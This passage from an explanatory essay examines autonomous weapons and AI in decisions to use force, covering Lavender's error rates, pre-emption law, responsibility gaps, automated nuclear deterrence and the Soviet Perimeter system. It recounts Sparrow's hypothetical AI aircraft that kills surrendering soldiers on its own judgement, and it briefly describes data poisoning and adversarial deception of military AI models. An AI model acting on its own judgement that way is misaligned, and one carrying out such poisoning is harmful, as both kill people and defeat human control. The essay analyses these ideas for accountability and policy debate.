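| Looks again, and half the threats get through meanwhile | 10 | 50 | 1,010 |

Looking again is better than either of the other choices unless about half or more of the real threats would get through during the wait. If half of the false alarms recur on the second look, that threshold falls to about a quarter.

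A ship with a missile seven seconds away cannot safely wait to check the threat again. A government watching tanks gather near its border usually can, although it may lose the advantage of striking first. It can also make waiting safer, for example by spreading its aircraft over more airfields so that a surprise attack would destroy fewer of them.

### Why are the real error rates so hard to know?

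The example assumed that the 99 per cent and 1 per cent rates were known. Engineers can estimate these rates for a missile interceptor by firing at targets on a test range. They cannot do the same for a system that predicts attacks, because a given rival may have launched one surprise attack in fifty years, or none. They have to train and test it on exercises, simulations and a handful of old cases, which are too few to establish a rate of one in a hundred.

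Conditions also change after training. A 2026 paper by ARI, an American AI policy group, gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in surveillance imagery. Its image recognition had been trained mainly on data from the American war in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and the Americans wanted to monitor refugee movements, Maven was not much use until its developers added satellite images of Ukraine. ARI warns that a model in this position gives confident but wrong answers, without any sign that something has changed. Under the striking rule, the p that a commander compares with the threshold may be one of those answers.

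An enemy will try to make the errors more frequent. ARI cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape led an image-recognition system to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A military opponent could similarly disguise a missile launcher as a lorry, or make an ordinary lorry look like a launcher to the system so that the other side kills its driver. Tests on unaltered objects don't measure how often such deception would cause errors.

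Sensors cannot detect intentions, so some alarms are impossible to verify even afterwards. If troops gather at a border and then go home, the alarm may have been false, or their government may have changed its mind, so the case is of little use for training or testing.

### One fault in a whole fleet

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors are spread across missions or concentrated in a few. If 1,000 drones each have a 1 per cent chance of striking something harmless on a mission, and their errors are independent, they will make about ten wrong strikes per mission, and rarely more than 16. If the 1 per cent instead comes from a single fault in their shared software that appears only in certain light, all 1,000 drones will strike harmless objects on about one mission in 100, and none will on the others. The average is still ten wrong strikes per mission, but someone who watched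 50 missions would more likely than not see no wrong strikes.

Soldiers also share faults, because they share training and rumours, but they differ more than copies of a program do. Patriot's overly broad criteria for identifying missiles were built into its software, so the fault did not depend on one nervous crew. An enemy could also plant a shared fault. ARI describes data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data so that the finished model consistently mistakes, for example, a type of civilian vehicle for a military one. The operators could not notice this at the time, because the model would be working as trained. Buying drones from several manufacturers would not help much if their models were all trained on the same images.

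One advantage of shared software is that a single correction can repair the whole fleet overnight. But someone has to find the fault first, and they may find it only after the weapons have made mistaken strikes.

### What is known about Lavender's errors?

Few error rates are public for systems that predict who is dangerous, but one exists for Lavender, Israel's database of suspected militants. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, quotes six Israeli intelligence officers as saying that the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. Four of them said it had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of those marked and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence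 behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, to confirm that the target was a man.

An error rate of 10 per cent would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so to keep the error rate that low, the system could wrongly mark no more than about one civilian in 600. If it had wrongly marked one in 200, about a quarter of the list would have been wrong.

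The officers described several ways in which the system's accuracy could have fallen. On days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, and when the definition of an operative was broad, the system flagged police and civil defence workers. A sample drawn at one threshold doesn't establish the error rate at a lower one. The 10 per cent figure also covers only errors about affiliation with Hamas. It leaves out cases in which a target had given his phone to a relative or was not at home when the bomb fell, as well as the civilians who died beside a correctly identified man. Two officers said that the army had permitted 15 or 20 such civilian deaths for each junior operative.

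The Israeli military disputes most of this. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders weigh expected civilian harm for each strike.

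The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. According to Abraham, who obtained the footage, the officer described a system that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants, and said his staff then set a threshold. The officer also insisted that people make the final decisions.

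In *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott suggests that both accounts may be accurate, because the military describes how its staff should work and the anonymous officers describe what they did under pressure. He cites the air force's own figure of 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because ten lawyers working separately would have had about 17 minutes for each target, and those strikes came before the reported approval of Lavender's list. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that anonymous testimony deserves more caution. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot settle the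 facts without access to the systems, but that the evidence points to the military using them more for speed than for accuracy.

*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that no independent body has audited the one-in-ten figure. Later work suggests why it could be too low. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research paper on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe the system's method as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with a few confirmed militants and measure how closely everyone else resembles them. The method doesn't require a set of confirmed civilians. Without one, the developers can't directly count how many civilians the system flags, because a person with a high score could be an undiscovered militant or a civilian.

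The war may also have made the scores less accurate. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* cites a 2024 Human Rights Watch analysis of Israeli military publications in which repeated changes of phone or address are grounds for suspicion. People who have fled their homes also change phones and addresses. Human Rights Watch cautioned that it did not know Lavender's exact inputs.

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a film named after the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. It features 24 anonymous insiders, some of whom describe bombing suspected junior militants at home at night, knowing that the suspects' families would die, according to News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026). The film has four times as many witnesses as in 2024, but it is not a fully independent check because Abraham worked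 on both projects. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. If they are right, a more accurate Lavender would have prevented only some of those deaths.

The military's own records may not help either. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu* claims that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after the algorithm had marked them. The claim is based on Ben Daniel's fiercely critical analysis, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). TRT is a Turkish state broadcaster openly hostile to Israel, so the claim needs better support. If it is true, nobody could work out the error rate from those records.

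### Would a machine without fear hold its fire?

Soldiers also kill people who are no threat, sometimes for reasons that don't apply to machines. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a case for autonomous weapons on this point in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A frightened soldier may shoot early to save his own life, but a robot doesn't need to protect itself and can wait until somebody fires at it. It also doesn't act out of revenge or discard evidence that contradicts expectations, a human failing that Arkin illustrated with the Vincennes. He also cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians.

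Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks an attack unless rules drawn from the laws of war permit it. He expects a robot with this software to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and he has supported a moratorium until someone shows that it can.

Under the striking rule, he is right in some situations. If a soldier at a checkpoint counts his own death as 20 times worse than killing a harmless driver, he will fire on a car speeding towards him when the probability that it is a threat is above 5 per cent. If a robot takes his place, with nobody behind it, and losing the robot is a tenth as bad as killing a harmless driver, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent, and waiting for a better look risks little. But this gain comes from the robot being expendable, so a robot that a person operates from a safe distance offers it too.

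When the machine guards a ship or a city, the people it protects die if it misses a threat. The threshold for firing may then stay near 5 per cent, and a perfectly calm machine would fire at the 9 per cent alarm just as a frightened officer would. Calm does not make the alarm more reliable. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors, which would make it more reliable, but an army could give the same sensors to a human crew.

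People also set the threshold, and they can do so in anger. One of Abraham's sources, a senior officer who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, which is very close to Arkin's argument. The officer added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He also described superiors shouting for more targets and his unit attacking at a lower threshold to provide them.

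Arkin compares a machine's decision with a soldier's, but the number of people wrongly killed also depends on how many decisions there are. Ben Daniel argues that precision became a reason to use more force, and notes that the army reported attacking 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. If analysts working by hand listed 50 people and got 20 per cent of them wrong, they would target ten people by mistake. A system with half their error rate and a list of 37,000 would target 3,700 people by mistake.

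## Can a machine lawfully strike first, and who answers for it?

Even a system that rarely struck the wrong target would need a legal basis for striking first. The law on the resort to force (*jus ad bellum*) determines whether a state may use force against another state. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs how it then fights. A strike can comply with one body of law and break the other, since an army that started an illegal war might still aim only at soldiers.

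### When may a state use force?

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against each other, but Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A literal reading rules out a pre-emptive strike, because an attack that is about to happen has not yet occurred. Lawyers who reject this reading usually appeal to an older standard, which comes from the Caroline case. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned the Caroline, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

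Many states and scholars read Webster's words as permitting anticipatory self-defence, meaning action against an imminent attack. Roscini (2026) writes in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that it is still debated whether customary law allows this. If it does, he argues, "imminent" must be read very strictly, to mean that the attack is unavoidable and so close that the defender has no time to try anything but force.

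Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, describe a looser view that some lawyers apply to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It lets a state act in the "last feasible window of opportunity", even if the attack is some way off. Suppose a government learns that its rival has decided on a nuclear attack next month and will move the missiles out of reach tomorrow. The looser view would let it strike today, but Roscini's would require it to try something else first. Roscini says a preventive strike has no basis in Article 51 or in what states generally accept. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel feared might one day help to produce weapons.

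Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if there is no reasonable alternative, such as negotiation or sanctions. The defender need not have tried these if it could reasonably expect them to fail. Force is judged proportionate by comparing it with the aim of stopping the attack, so a country that has lost one ship may sink two if stopping the attack requires it. But a response much larger than the attack suggests some other aim. In 2003 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had responded disproportionately when it destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels after a mine damaged one American warship.

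### Standing orders to pre-empt

Webster also wrote that the extent of the right depends on "the circumstances of each particular case", but people write a standing order before those circumstances exist. They are in effect claiming that whenever certain signs appear, an attack will be imminent and only force can stop it.

That claim is nearly always true of a missile in flight. The attack has begun, so even the literal reading of Article 51 allows the defender to shoot the missile down, and lawyers presume that peaceful means would not stop it. A Phalanx gun can therefore fire within limits its crew set hours earlier.

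The claim is much weaker for a pre-emptive strike, because sensors cannot detect some of the decisive facts. For example, a mediator may have won a promise an hour earlier. Troop movements can also be a bluff, and Deeks and colleagues cite Iraq's moves towards the Kuwaiti border in the 1990s. An algorithm would have to take account of politics, economic interests and psychology as well as troops. Its programmers would also have to turn "necessary" and "proportionate" into precise code, although governments disagree about what these words mean and change their positions when a new administration takes office.

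Webster's condition that there be no moment for deliberation gives a good argument for automation when a missile is seven seconds away, because a machine can act without deliberating. But a state that automates pre-emption gives up deliberation in advance, even for days when it would have had an hour to think. Harper (2024), in *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?*, doubts that machines can reproduce every dimension of human decision-making, and her concerns include missed opportunities for peace. A machine that fires on a fixed list of signs can't take such opportunities into account unless someone has included them in its instructions.

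A standing order is easier to defend if people issue it during a crisis and it expires soon. Suppose a government has strong evidence that its rival will attack that night, and talks have failed. The government orders a weapon to destroy missile launchers as they leave their shelters over the next half hour. People have judged from current facts that the attack is imminent and force is necessary, and the machine chooses only the moment and the individual launcher. If the same order is still in force a week later, nobody has made that judgement about the day the weapon fires.

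Deeks and colleagues think automatic responses are most likely to be needed against cyberattacks, which can unfold too fast for people. Even then, they would restrict the software to the least forceful action that halts the attack until a human can evaluate it, and leave any wider counter-offensive to political and military leaders. Another reason for restraint is that the attacker can be hard to identify. An attacker can route a cyberattack through computers in a third country, and an automatic reply would then hit an uninvolved state. Identification can also be slow after a physical attack. South Korea took several weeks to attribute the 2010 sinking of one of its warships to North Korea.

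### Who takes a country to war?

Scholars disagree somewhat about whether software could start a war. Deeks and colleagues consider a computer with the final say over going to war science fiction for now, but they worry that two automatic cyber defences could fight each other into an armed conflict before either government noticed. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, think that AI will soon and inevitably contribute more directly to decisions on war. They say it could act alone, in automated self-defence, or advise leaders. They had already argued in *AI and the Decision to Go to War* that governments would feel they had to match their rivals.

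Erskine and Miller give better evidence for AI advising leaders on the use of force than for AI making the decision itself. They point to AI companies that supply language models to American defence and intelligence agencies, and to reports that contractors have tested software for anticipating attacks. This does not show that any government plans to let software start hostilities. But leaders who keep the final decision may still leave much of it to software. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will mistake fluent output for considered judgement and hand over their responsibility along with the analysis.

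Deeks and colleagues describe how this could happen even with well-informed leaders. A small bias in one program's assessment feeds into a second program, which skews a third, so that software largely determines the options a president has to choose from. Overruling the machine is also frightening, because a leader who ignores a correct warning may lose a city. Deeks and colleagues recommend that a program that puts the chance of attack at 90 per cent should also show its evidence, such as satellite images of troops and stockpiles. Leaders could then add what they know and notice what is missing. They could also use the evidence to justify their decision to other governments, which are unlikely to accept a computer's recommendation as a reason for going to war.

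Domestic law, including a country's constitution, may also limit delegation. In *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024), Deeks argues that letting a system initiate force, perhaps because hypersonic missiles leave so little time, may amount to delegating the decision for war. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents and Congress have long disputed how much force a president may start alone, so a president who switched on such a system would be delegating a power whose limits are unsettled.

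### What can people settle before activation?

Once a war is under way, humanitarian law imposes three main duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality, which has a different meaning here than in self-defence, makes an attack unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are practical steps that reduce civilian harm, such as verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. People can carry out part of each duty in advance.

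| Duty | What people can settle before activation | What may need judgement during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Which types of object are military, and an area where civilian look-alikes are rare | Whether this object is of that type, and whether the soldiers near it have surrendered |
| Proportionality | The size of the warhead, zones where the weapon may not fire, and the usual value of the target | Who has just entered the blast area, and how much this target still matters |
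| Precautions | Tests, the choice of weapon, and limits on time and area | Whether a new fact means that the attack must stop |

Distinction is easiest to apply to objects that are military by nature, such as a warship or an air-defence radar. It is hardest to apply to people, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains legal protection at once. An attacker must also presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Meeting a low strike threshold is therefore not enough to make an attack lawful. An alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being right would hardly justify an attack on people in a lorry, even if a missed threat would do far more harm than a false strike.

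Proportionality is harder to settle in advance because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, which are different in kind and can both change. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage on the morning the enemy needs to cross it and very little by evening. Software could help with civilian harm. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes systems that use sensors to detect passing civilians and pause the attack. But these systems would not detect that the enemy had already crossed by another bridge, which would reduce the military advantage of the strike.

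Australia's Human Rights Commission regards autonomous weapons as incompatible with distinction and proportionality, according to The Strategist's *Modernising defence must respect international humanitarian law*. That view seems too broad for a naval gun firing at missiles over open water, where there may be no civilians within miles, but it is more persuasive for a weapon that searches a city for fighters. Anews reports that the Red Cross concentrates on how hard it is to predict and limit what the weapon will do. This is probably the more useful test, because officers can judge an attack in advance only if they can foresee roughly what it will involve.

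The duty to call off an attack is hard to meet with a weapon that has no radio link. Nobody could have recalled the ten quadcopters that reportedly searched for targets near Bakhmut after they switched to autonomous attack, whatever the unit then learned. An army that uses such a weapon has to rely on the weapon's sensors to detect a reason to stop, or keep the flight so short that little can change.

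### Hostile act and hostile intent

Soldiers rarely apply the Caroline test themselves. They follow rules of engagement, a military's orders on when, where and against whom they may use force. American standing rules let a commander defend his unit against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) and against demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of imminent force). Under these rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate", which leaves commanders more room than Roscini's reading leaves governments.

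Typical signs of hostile intent include aiming a weapon, tracking a ship with a targeting radar, closing to firing range and ignoring warnings. An innocent aircraft can show some of these signs, as the airliner that the Vincennes shot down did, and the American rules call for an assessment of all the facts known at the time. Programmers may still be tempted to define a threat in software by these signs alone, because sensors can detect most of them.

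In a war, a government can also declare an enemy force hostile. The government's troops may then attack members of that force because of who they are, without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent. A machine then only has to recognise a target such as a tank, which is easier than judging intent. Civilians are still protected, and so are soldiers who surrender.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

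If the machine gets it wrong, it can be surprisingly hard to say who is to blame. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes the best-known argument, starting from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow considers this the least that an army owes its enemies. In his view, killing people without anyone being answerable treats them like vermin, and their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute a war crime that has no culprit.

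Sparrow then imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. He considers three candidates for blame.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, and a system that learns from experience can make choices they did not intend and could not predict. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

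Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells may land in the wrong place, and he answers for them. Sparrow agrees that this works for existing autonomous weapons. But he argues that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for a choice he did not control.

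Holding the machine itself responsible would require being able to punish it, and punishment makes sense only if the machine can suffer in a way that matters morally. Sparrow doubts that this will ever be possible. If a machine could suffer in this way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a moral person at risk.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough to escape their commander's control but are not mature enough to be blamed for what they do. An army could declare the commanding officer responsible, but it would risk doing him a serious injustice. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

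### Can existing law close the gap?

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander is liable for crimes by his forces if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine, called command responsibility, requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. It does cover a general who lets his officers release weapons recklessly. A careless officer may still escape conviction because the court usually requires intent and knowledge for war crimes, although his own army could discipline him for neglecting his duty.

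A more promising reply is that whoever activates the weapon answers for activating it. Schieman, discussing Sparrow's argument, grants that people are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what lethal robots do after they release them. The officer did not choose the particular victim, but he chose the place, the duration and the types of target, and he knew or should have known how often the system went wrong. If he sends a poorly tested weapon into a town, he is to blame for taking that risk. The parents in Sparrow's analogy differ because they do not arm their grown-up children and send them into a town.

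This reply does not cover an officer who took every reasonable care before the machine did something nobody could have foreseen, and who therefore does not deserve punishment. But Sparrow accepts that wars involve accidents for which nobody is to blame, and he objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. The size of the gap therefore depends on how often such a weapon surprises careful users. An army can reduce it by refusing to use weapons it cannot predict well.

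Human decisions often leave an accountability gap in practice too. The US Navy knew that one of its captains had authorised the missiles that shot down Iran Air 655, but it punished nobody. Identifying who made a decision does not ensure accountability if the institution is unwilling to punish that person.

States also answer for what their armed forces do. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* describes this kind of responsibility as relatively neglected. Holding the state responsible avoids much of Sparrow's problem, because the state owns the weapon, chose to deploy it and can pay compensation without anyone having to prove what a programmer was thinking. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner, without admitting liability. But compensation does not punish anyone,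 so it would not give Sparrow all that he asks for.

Lawyers also disagree about honest mistakes. If Article 51 requires a real attack, a state breaks the law whenever it strikes a threat that did not exist. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, has tentatively suggested an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot defence. For an autonomous weapon, reasonableness would depend largely on how carefully the state had built and reviewed it before use. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI strengthens a trend towards judging states by effects rather than intentions, because an opaque system makes it hard to establish anyone's state of mind. That approach makes practical sense, because a state that could plead confusion about its own software would have less reason to understand it.

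### Is it wrong for a machine to kill a person?

Even if the machine made no mistakes and an officer accepted full responsibility, some people would still object that letting a machine decide that a person should die violates human dignity. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, made this argument in 2013. A soldier who sees his enemy can recognise him as a human being and decide to spare him, while a machine processes him as a set of measurements. On this view, the victim is wronged even if a soldier would have lawfully killed him in the same situation.

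It is not clear why this would condemn autonomous weapons but not artillery. A gunner who fires at coordinates 20 kilometres away never sees the people he kills either, and nobody considers the particular person a landmine kills. In *Robots and Respect*, a later paper defending the objection, Sparrow concedes that its strongest form depends on treating the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool that soldiers use to kill, what counts as respect depends largely on convention. He still thinks convention is enough to support a ban. Conventions can matter a great deal in war, as they do in the treatment of the dead.

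The main reply to the dignity objection is that surviving matters more to civilians than who decides their death. If careful machines would kill 50 civilians in a campaign and soldiers would kill 80, someone who rejects the machines for the sake of dignity accepts 30 more deaths. This reply would be very strong if those numbers were reliable, but nobody has established that machines would do better in a real campaign, and an army might use them to carry out many more attacks. The objection also has little force when a machine destroys an incoming missile, since no person is its target.

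### The launcher that seems ready to fire

Suppose a country keeps armed drones circling on its own side of a border, with orders to destroy any missile launcher that appears to be preparing to fire. Their software looks for a launcher raising its missile to the vertical, because the crew may then be able to fire within minutes. One night a drone detects a launcher raising its missile in a field 40 kilometres inside the neighbouring country.

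If the countries are at peace, the strike is very hard to justify. It fails a literal reading of Article 51 because nobody has attacked. It probably also fails the test of imminence, because the crew may be training or preparing to test the missile over the sea. Even a correct prediction of a launch would not establish whom the missile is meant for. The order also leaves no time to telephone the neighbour or rely on missile defence. A strike on one launcher might well be proportionate, but it would still fail the test of necessity. Under American-style rules of engagement, a commander would weigh the raised missile as a sign of hostile intent, along with everything else he knows.

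The case is stronger in a crisis, when people have good evidence that the neighbour has decided to attack that night. The raised missile then confirms what they already have reason to believe. On the looser view of pre-emption, the strike could be lawful if this was the last chance to stop a nuclear attack. On Roscini's view, it would depend on whether the attack was unavoidable and no other defence would work. Either way, the people who issued the order would need to keep checking the evidence and be able to cancel the order within minutes.

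Now suppose the neighbour has fired 30 missiles since morning. The country clearly has the right to defend itself, and its government has declared the missile force hostile. A launcher is a military objective whether or not its missile is raised, so the drone no longer has to assess the crew's intent, but it still has to distinguish a launcher from a mobile crane. Commanders can make that easier by excluding building sites and ports, and they can keep the drones away from housing, where an exploding missile might kill hundreds. If the launcher is beside a block of flats, somebody has to weigh the danger to the residents against the danger to the people the missile would otherwise hit, and the drone's camera shows only the area around the launcher.

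Finally, suppose the drone hits a crane and kills its driver. If the developers knew that the software confused cranes with launchers and kept quiet, they deserve much of the blame. If they warned the army and an officer sent the drone over a building site anyway, the officer deserves much of it. If everyone tested carefully and the error came from an odd pattern of snow on the crane's arm, there may be nobody to punish. The state would still have good reason to compensate the driver's family and stop using the software until engineers had corrected it. Those who object on grounds of dignity would add, correctly, that no human being considered whether the driver should die, but the same would be true if a gunner had mistaken the crane for a launcher on a blurred image.

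## Would an automatic response deter an attacker?

A government might build an automatic response hoping that it never fires. A rival has little reason to attack if it is sure that attacking will bring disaster on itself, and a machine may seem more likely to respond than a president with minutes to decide.

### Why give up the choice?

A threat deters only if the other side believes it, and threats of nuclear retaliation can be hard to believe. Suppose an enemy has destroyed a country's army but spared its cities. Firing nuclear missiles would not bring the army back, and the enemy would probably destroy the cities in reply. An enemy who expects the country's leaders to hold back for these reasons may attack. The doubt is greater when the threat protects another country. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, questioned whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

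The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a side can make its threat believable by giving up its freedom to choose. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automatic nuclear response would work similarly, because a computer runs its program even when carrying out the threat has become pointless.

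Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, took this logic to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer wired to bombs that would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear weapons exploded over the United States. Kahn saw that it had most of the qualities planners want in a deterrent, since it was terrifying and almost certain to respond. He rejected it because nobody could control it, so one fault or miscalculation would kill everyone.

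How likely a response has to be depends on the stakes. Let r be the attacker's estimate of the probability that the victim responds, G what the attack gains if there is no response, and L what the attacker loses if there is one. On average, attacking is worth (1 − r) × G − r × L. This is negative, and the threat deters a calculating attacker, when

r > G / (G + L).

Suppose an attacker would gain 1 by seizing an island unopposed and lose 3 overall if its owner responded. He is deterred if he thinks the chance of a response is above 25 per cent. If he thinks there is only a 15 per cent chance that the owner will fight for the island, he attacks. An automatic response that he considers 90 per cent certain would stop him.

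For a nuclear attack on a country's homeland, L might be 99 times G, and the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Leaders who still have missiles after such an attack seem at least that likely to use them, so automation adds little deterrence. It adds most where people doubt the threat, often because carrying it out would be foolish.

### Do people find automated threats more believable?

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested Schelling's logic on the British public and members of Parliament. Participants read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In the first version, the warning is vague. In the others, Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon, and either keeps the decision for himself or hands it to an AI system that launches as soon as Russian sensors detect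 a NATO missile or strike aircraft.

Among 800 members of the public, automating the threat raised the average estimate of Russia's likelihood of firing by about 12 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 11 to 20 per cent. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, the researchers removed the sentence saying a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but they were not clearly more willing to give in to it.

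The 117 MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39 per cent whether or not a machine was in charge. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. This fits Schelling's theory poorly, because he argued that people give in when they find a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. An AI launch system may also have given them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

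This modestly supports the theory, and it concerns blackmail by an invader, which is harder to make believable than a promise to retaliate if attacked. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had also confirmed that the system was switched on, which a real rival could seldom be so sure of.

### The cost of a false activation

The condition for deterrence covers only cases where the rival is thinking of attacking, but an automatic system can also fire when nobody has attacked. Suppose a country faces a 0.5 per cent risk of deliberate attack each year, and an automatic response cuts this to 0.2 per cent but adds a 0.4 per cent risk of false activation. The total risk of war rises to 0.6 per cent a year, even though deterrence has improved. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one war rises from about 14 to about 17 per cent.

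With these invented numbers, an advocate would have to establish that the system's risk of false activation is below 0.3 per cent a year, because only then does the system make war less likely. To demonstrate that from experience with the usual 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 1,000 years of operation without a false activation. The claimed fall in the risk of deliberate attack is just as hard to check, since nobody can count the attacks a rival decided against.

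The trade-off is better if the system is switched on only in a crisis. Suppose half the year's risk of deliberate attack falls in one tense month, and the system runs only then. It removes 0.15 points of that risk and adds about 0.03 points of false activation, so the total risk falls to 0.38 per cent. But false alarms may also be more common in a crisis, when forces are moving and both sides are jamming each other's communications. If they were more than four and a half times as common, the system would add more risk than it removed.

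### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union designed such a system for use in a crisis. Its official name was Perimeter, and Westerners often call it the Dead Hand. Much of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it. The system went on combat duty in 1985 and was "partially automatic", according to West Hawaii Today (2012). In Yarynich's account, it worked as follows:

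1. A senior leader switches the system on in a crisis. Until then it is largely dormant.
2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If it detects an explosion, it checks whether communication links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down, because commanders are presumably alive to give orders.
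4. If the links are dead, it transfers launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If the officers decide to launch, they fire command rockets, which fly across the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles.

Former Soviet officials have contradicted each other about the last two steps. In 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that would launch everything automatically once its sensors detected an attack, even if every commander was dead. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on strategy, said the same year that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a defence adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, said in 1993 that the system had been operational by the early 1980s but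 was not completely automatic.

Most of these statements are consistent if there were two designs. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the period, concluded that the Soviets drew up a fully automatic version, thought it crazy, and built one that left the launch to three duty officers. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, draws on his book and dates Soviet interest in a fully automatic version to the early 1980s. Korobushin's account still doesn't fit, and Russia has never published the design.

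If Hoffman is right, Perimeter was not an autonomous weapon system. People switched it on and officers decided whether to launch, while the machine determined who had the authority. It is less clear how freely the officers could have decided. They would have known that the sensors indicated a nuclear explosion and that Moscow was silent, with no way to ask anyone else, so they would have been very hard to persuade that it was a false alarm.

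Yarynich thought that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. Without it, a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning would have had to launch at once or risk losing the chance to retaliate. With Perimeter on, he could wait for proof, knowing that somebody would respond if he died. Perimeter also had an advantage over a system that reacts to missiles in flight. The false warning of 1983 would not have set it off by itself, because no weapon exploded.

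Some risk remains, though. The American research organisation RAND modelled three routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict, one of which was a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand. The United States had its own rockets for broadcasting launch orders, but fear of accidents kept it from combining them into anything like the Dead Hand, according to *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (Reiner and Wehsener, 2019).

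### Does America need a dead hand?

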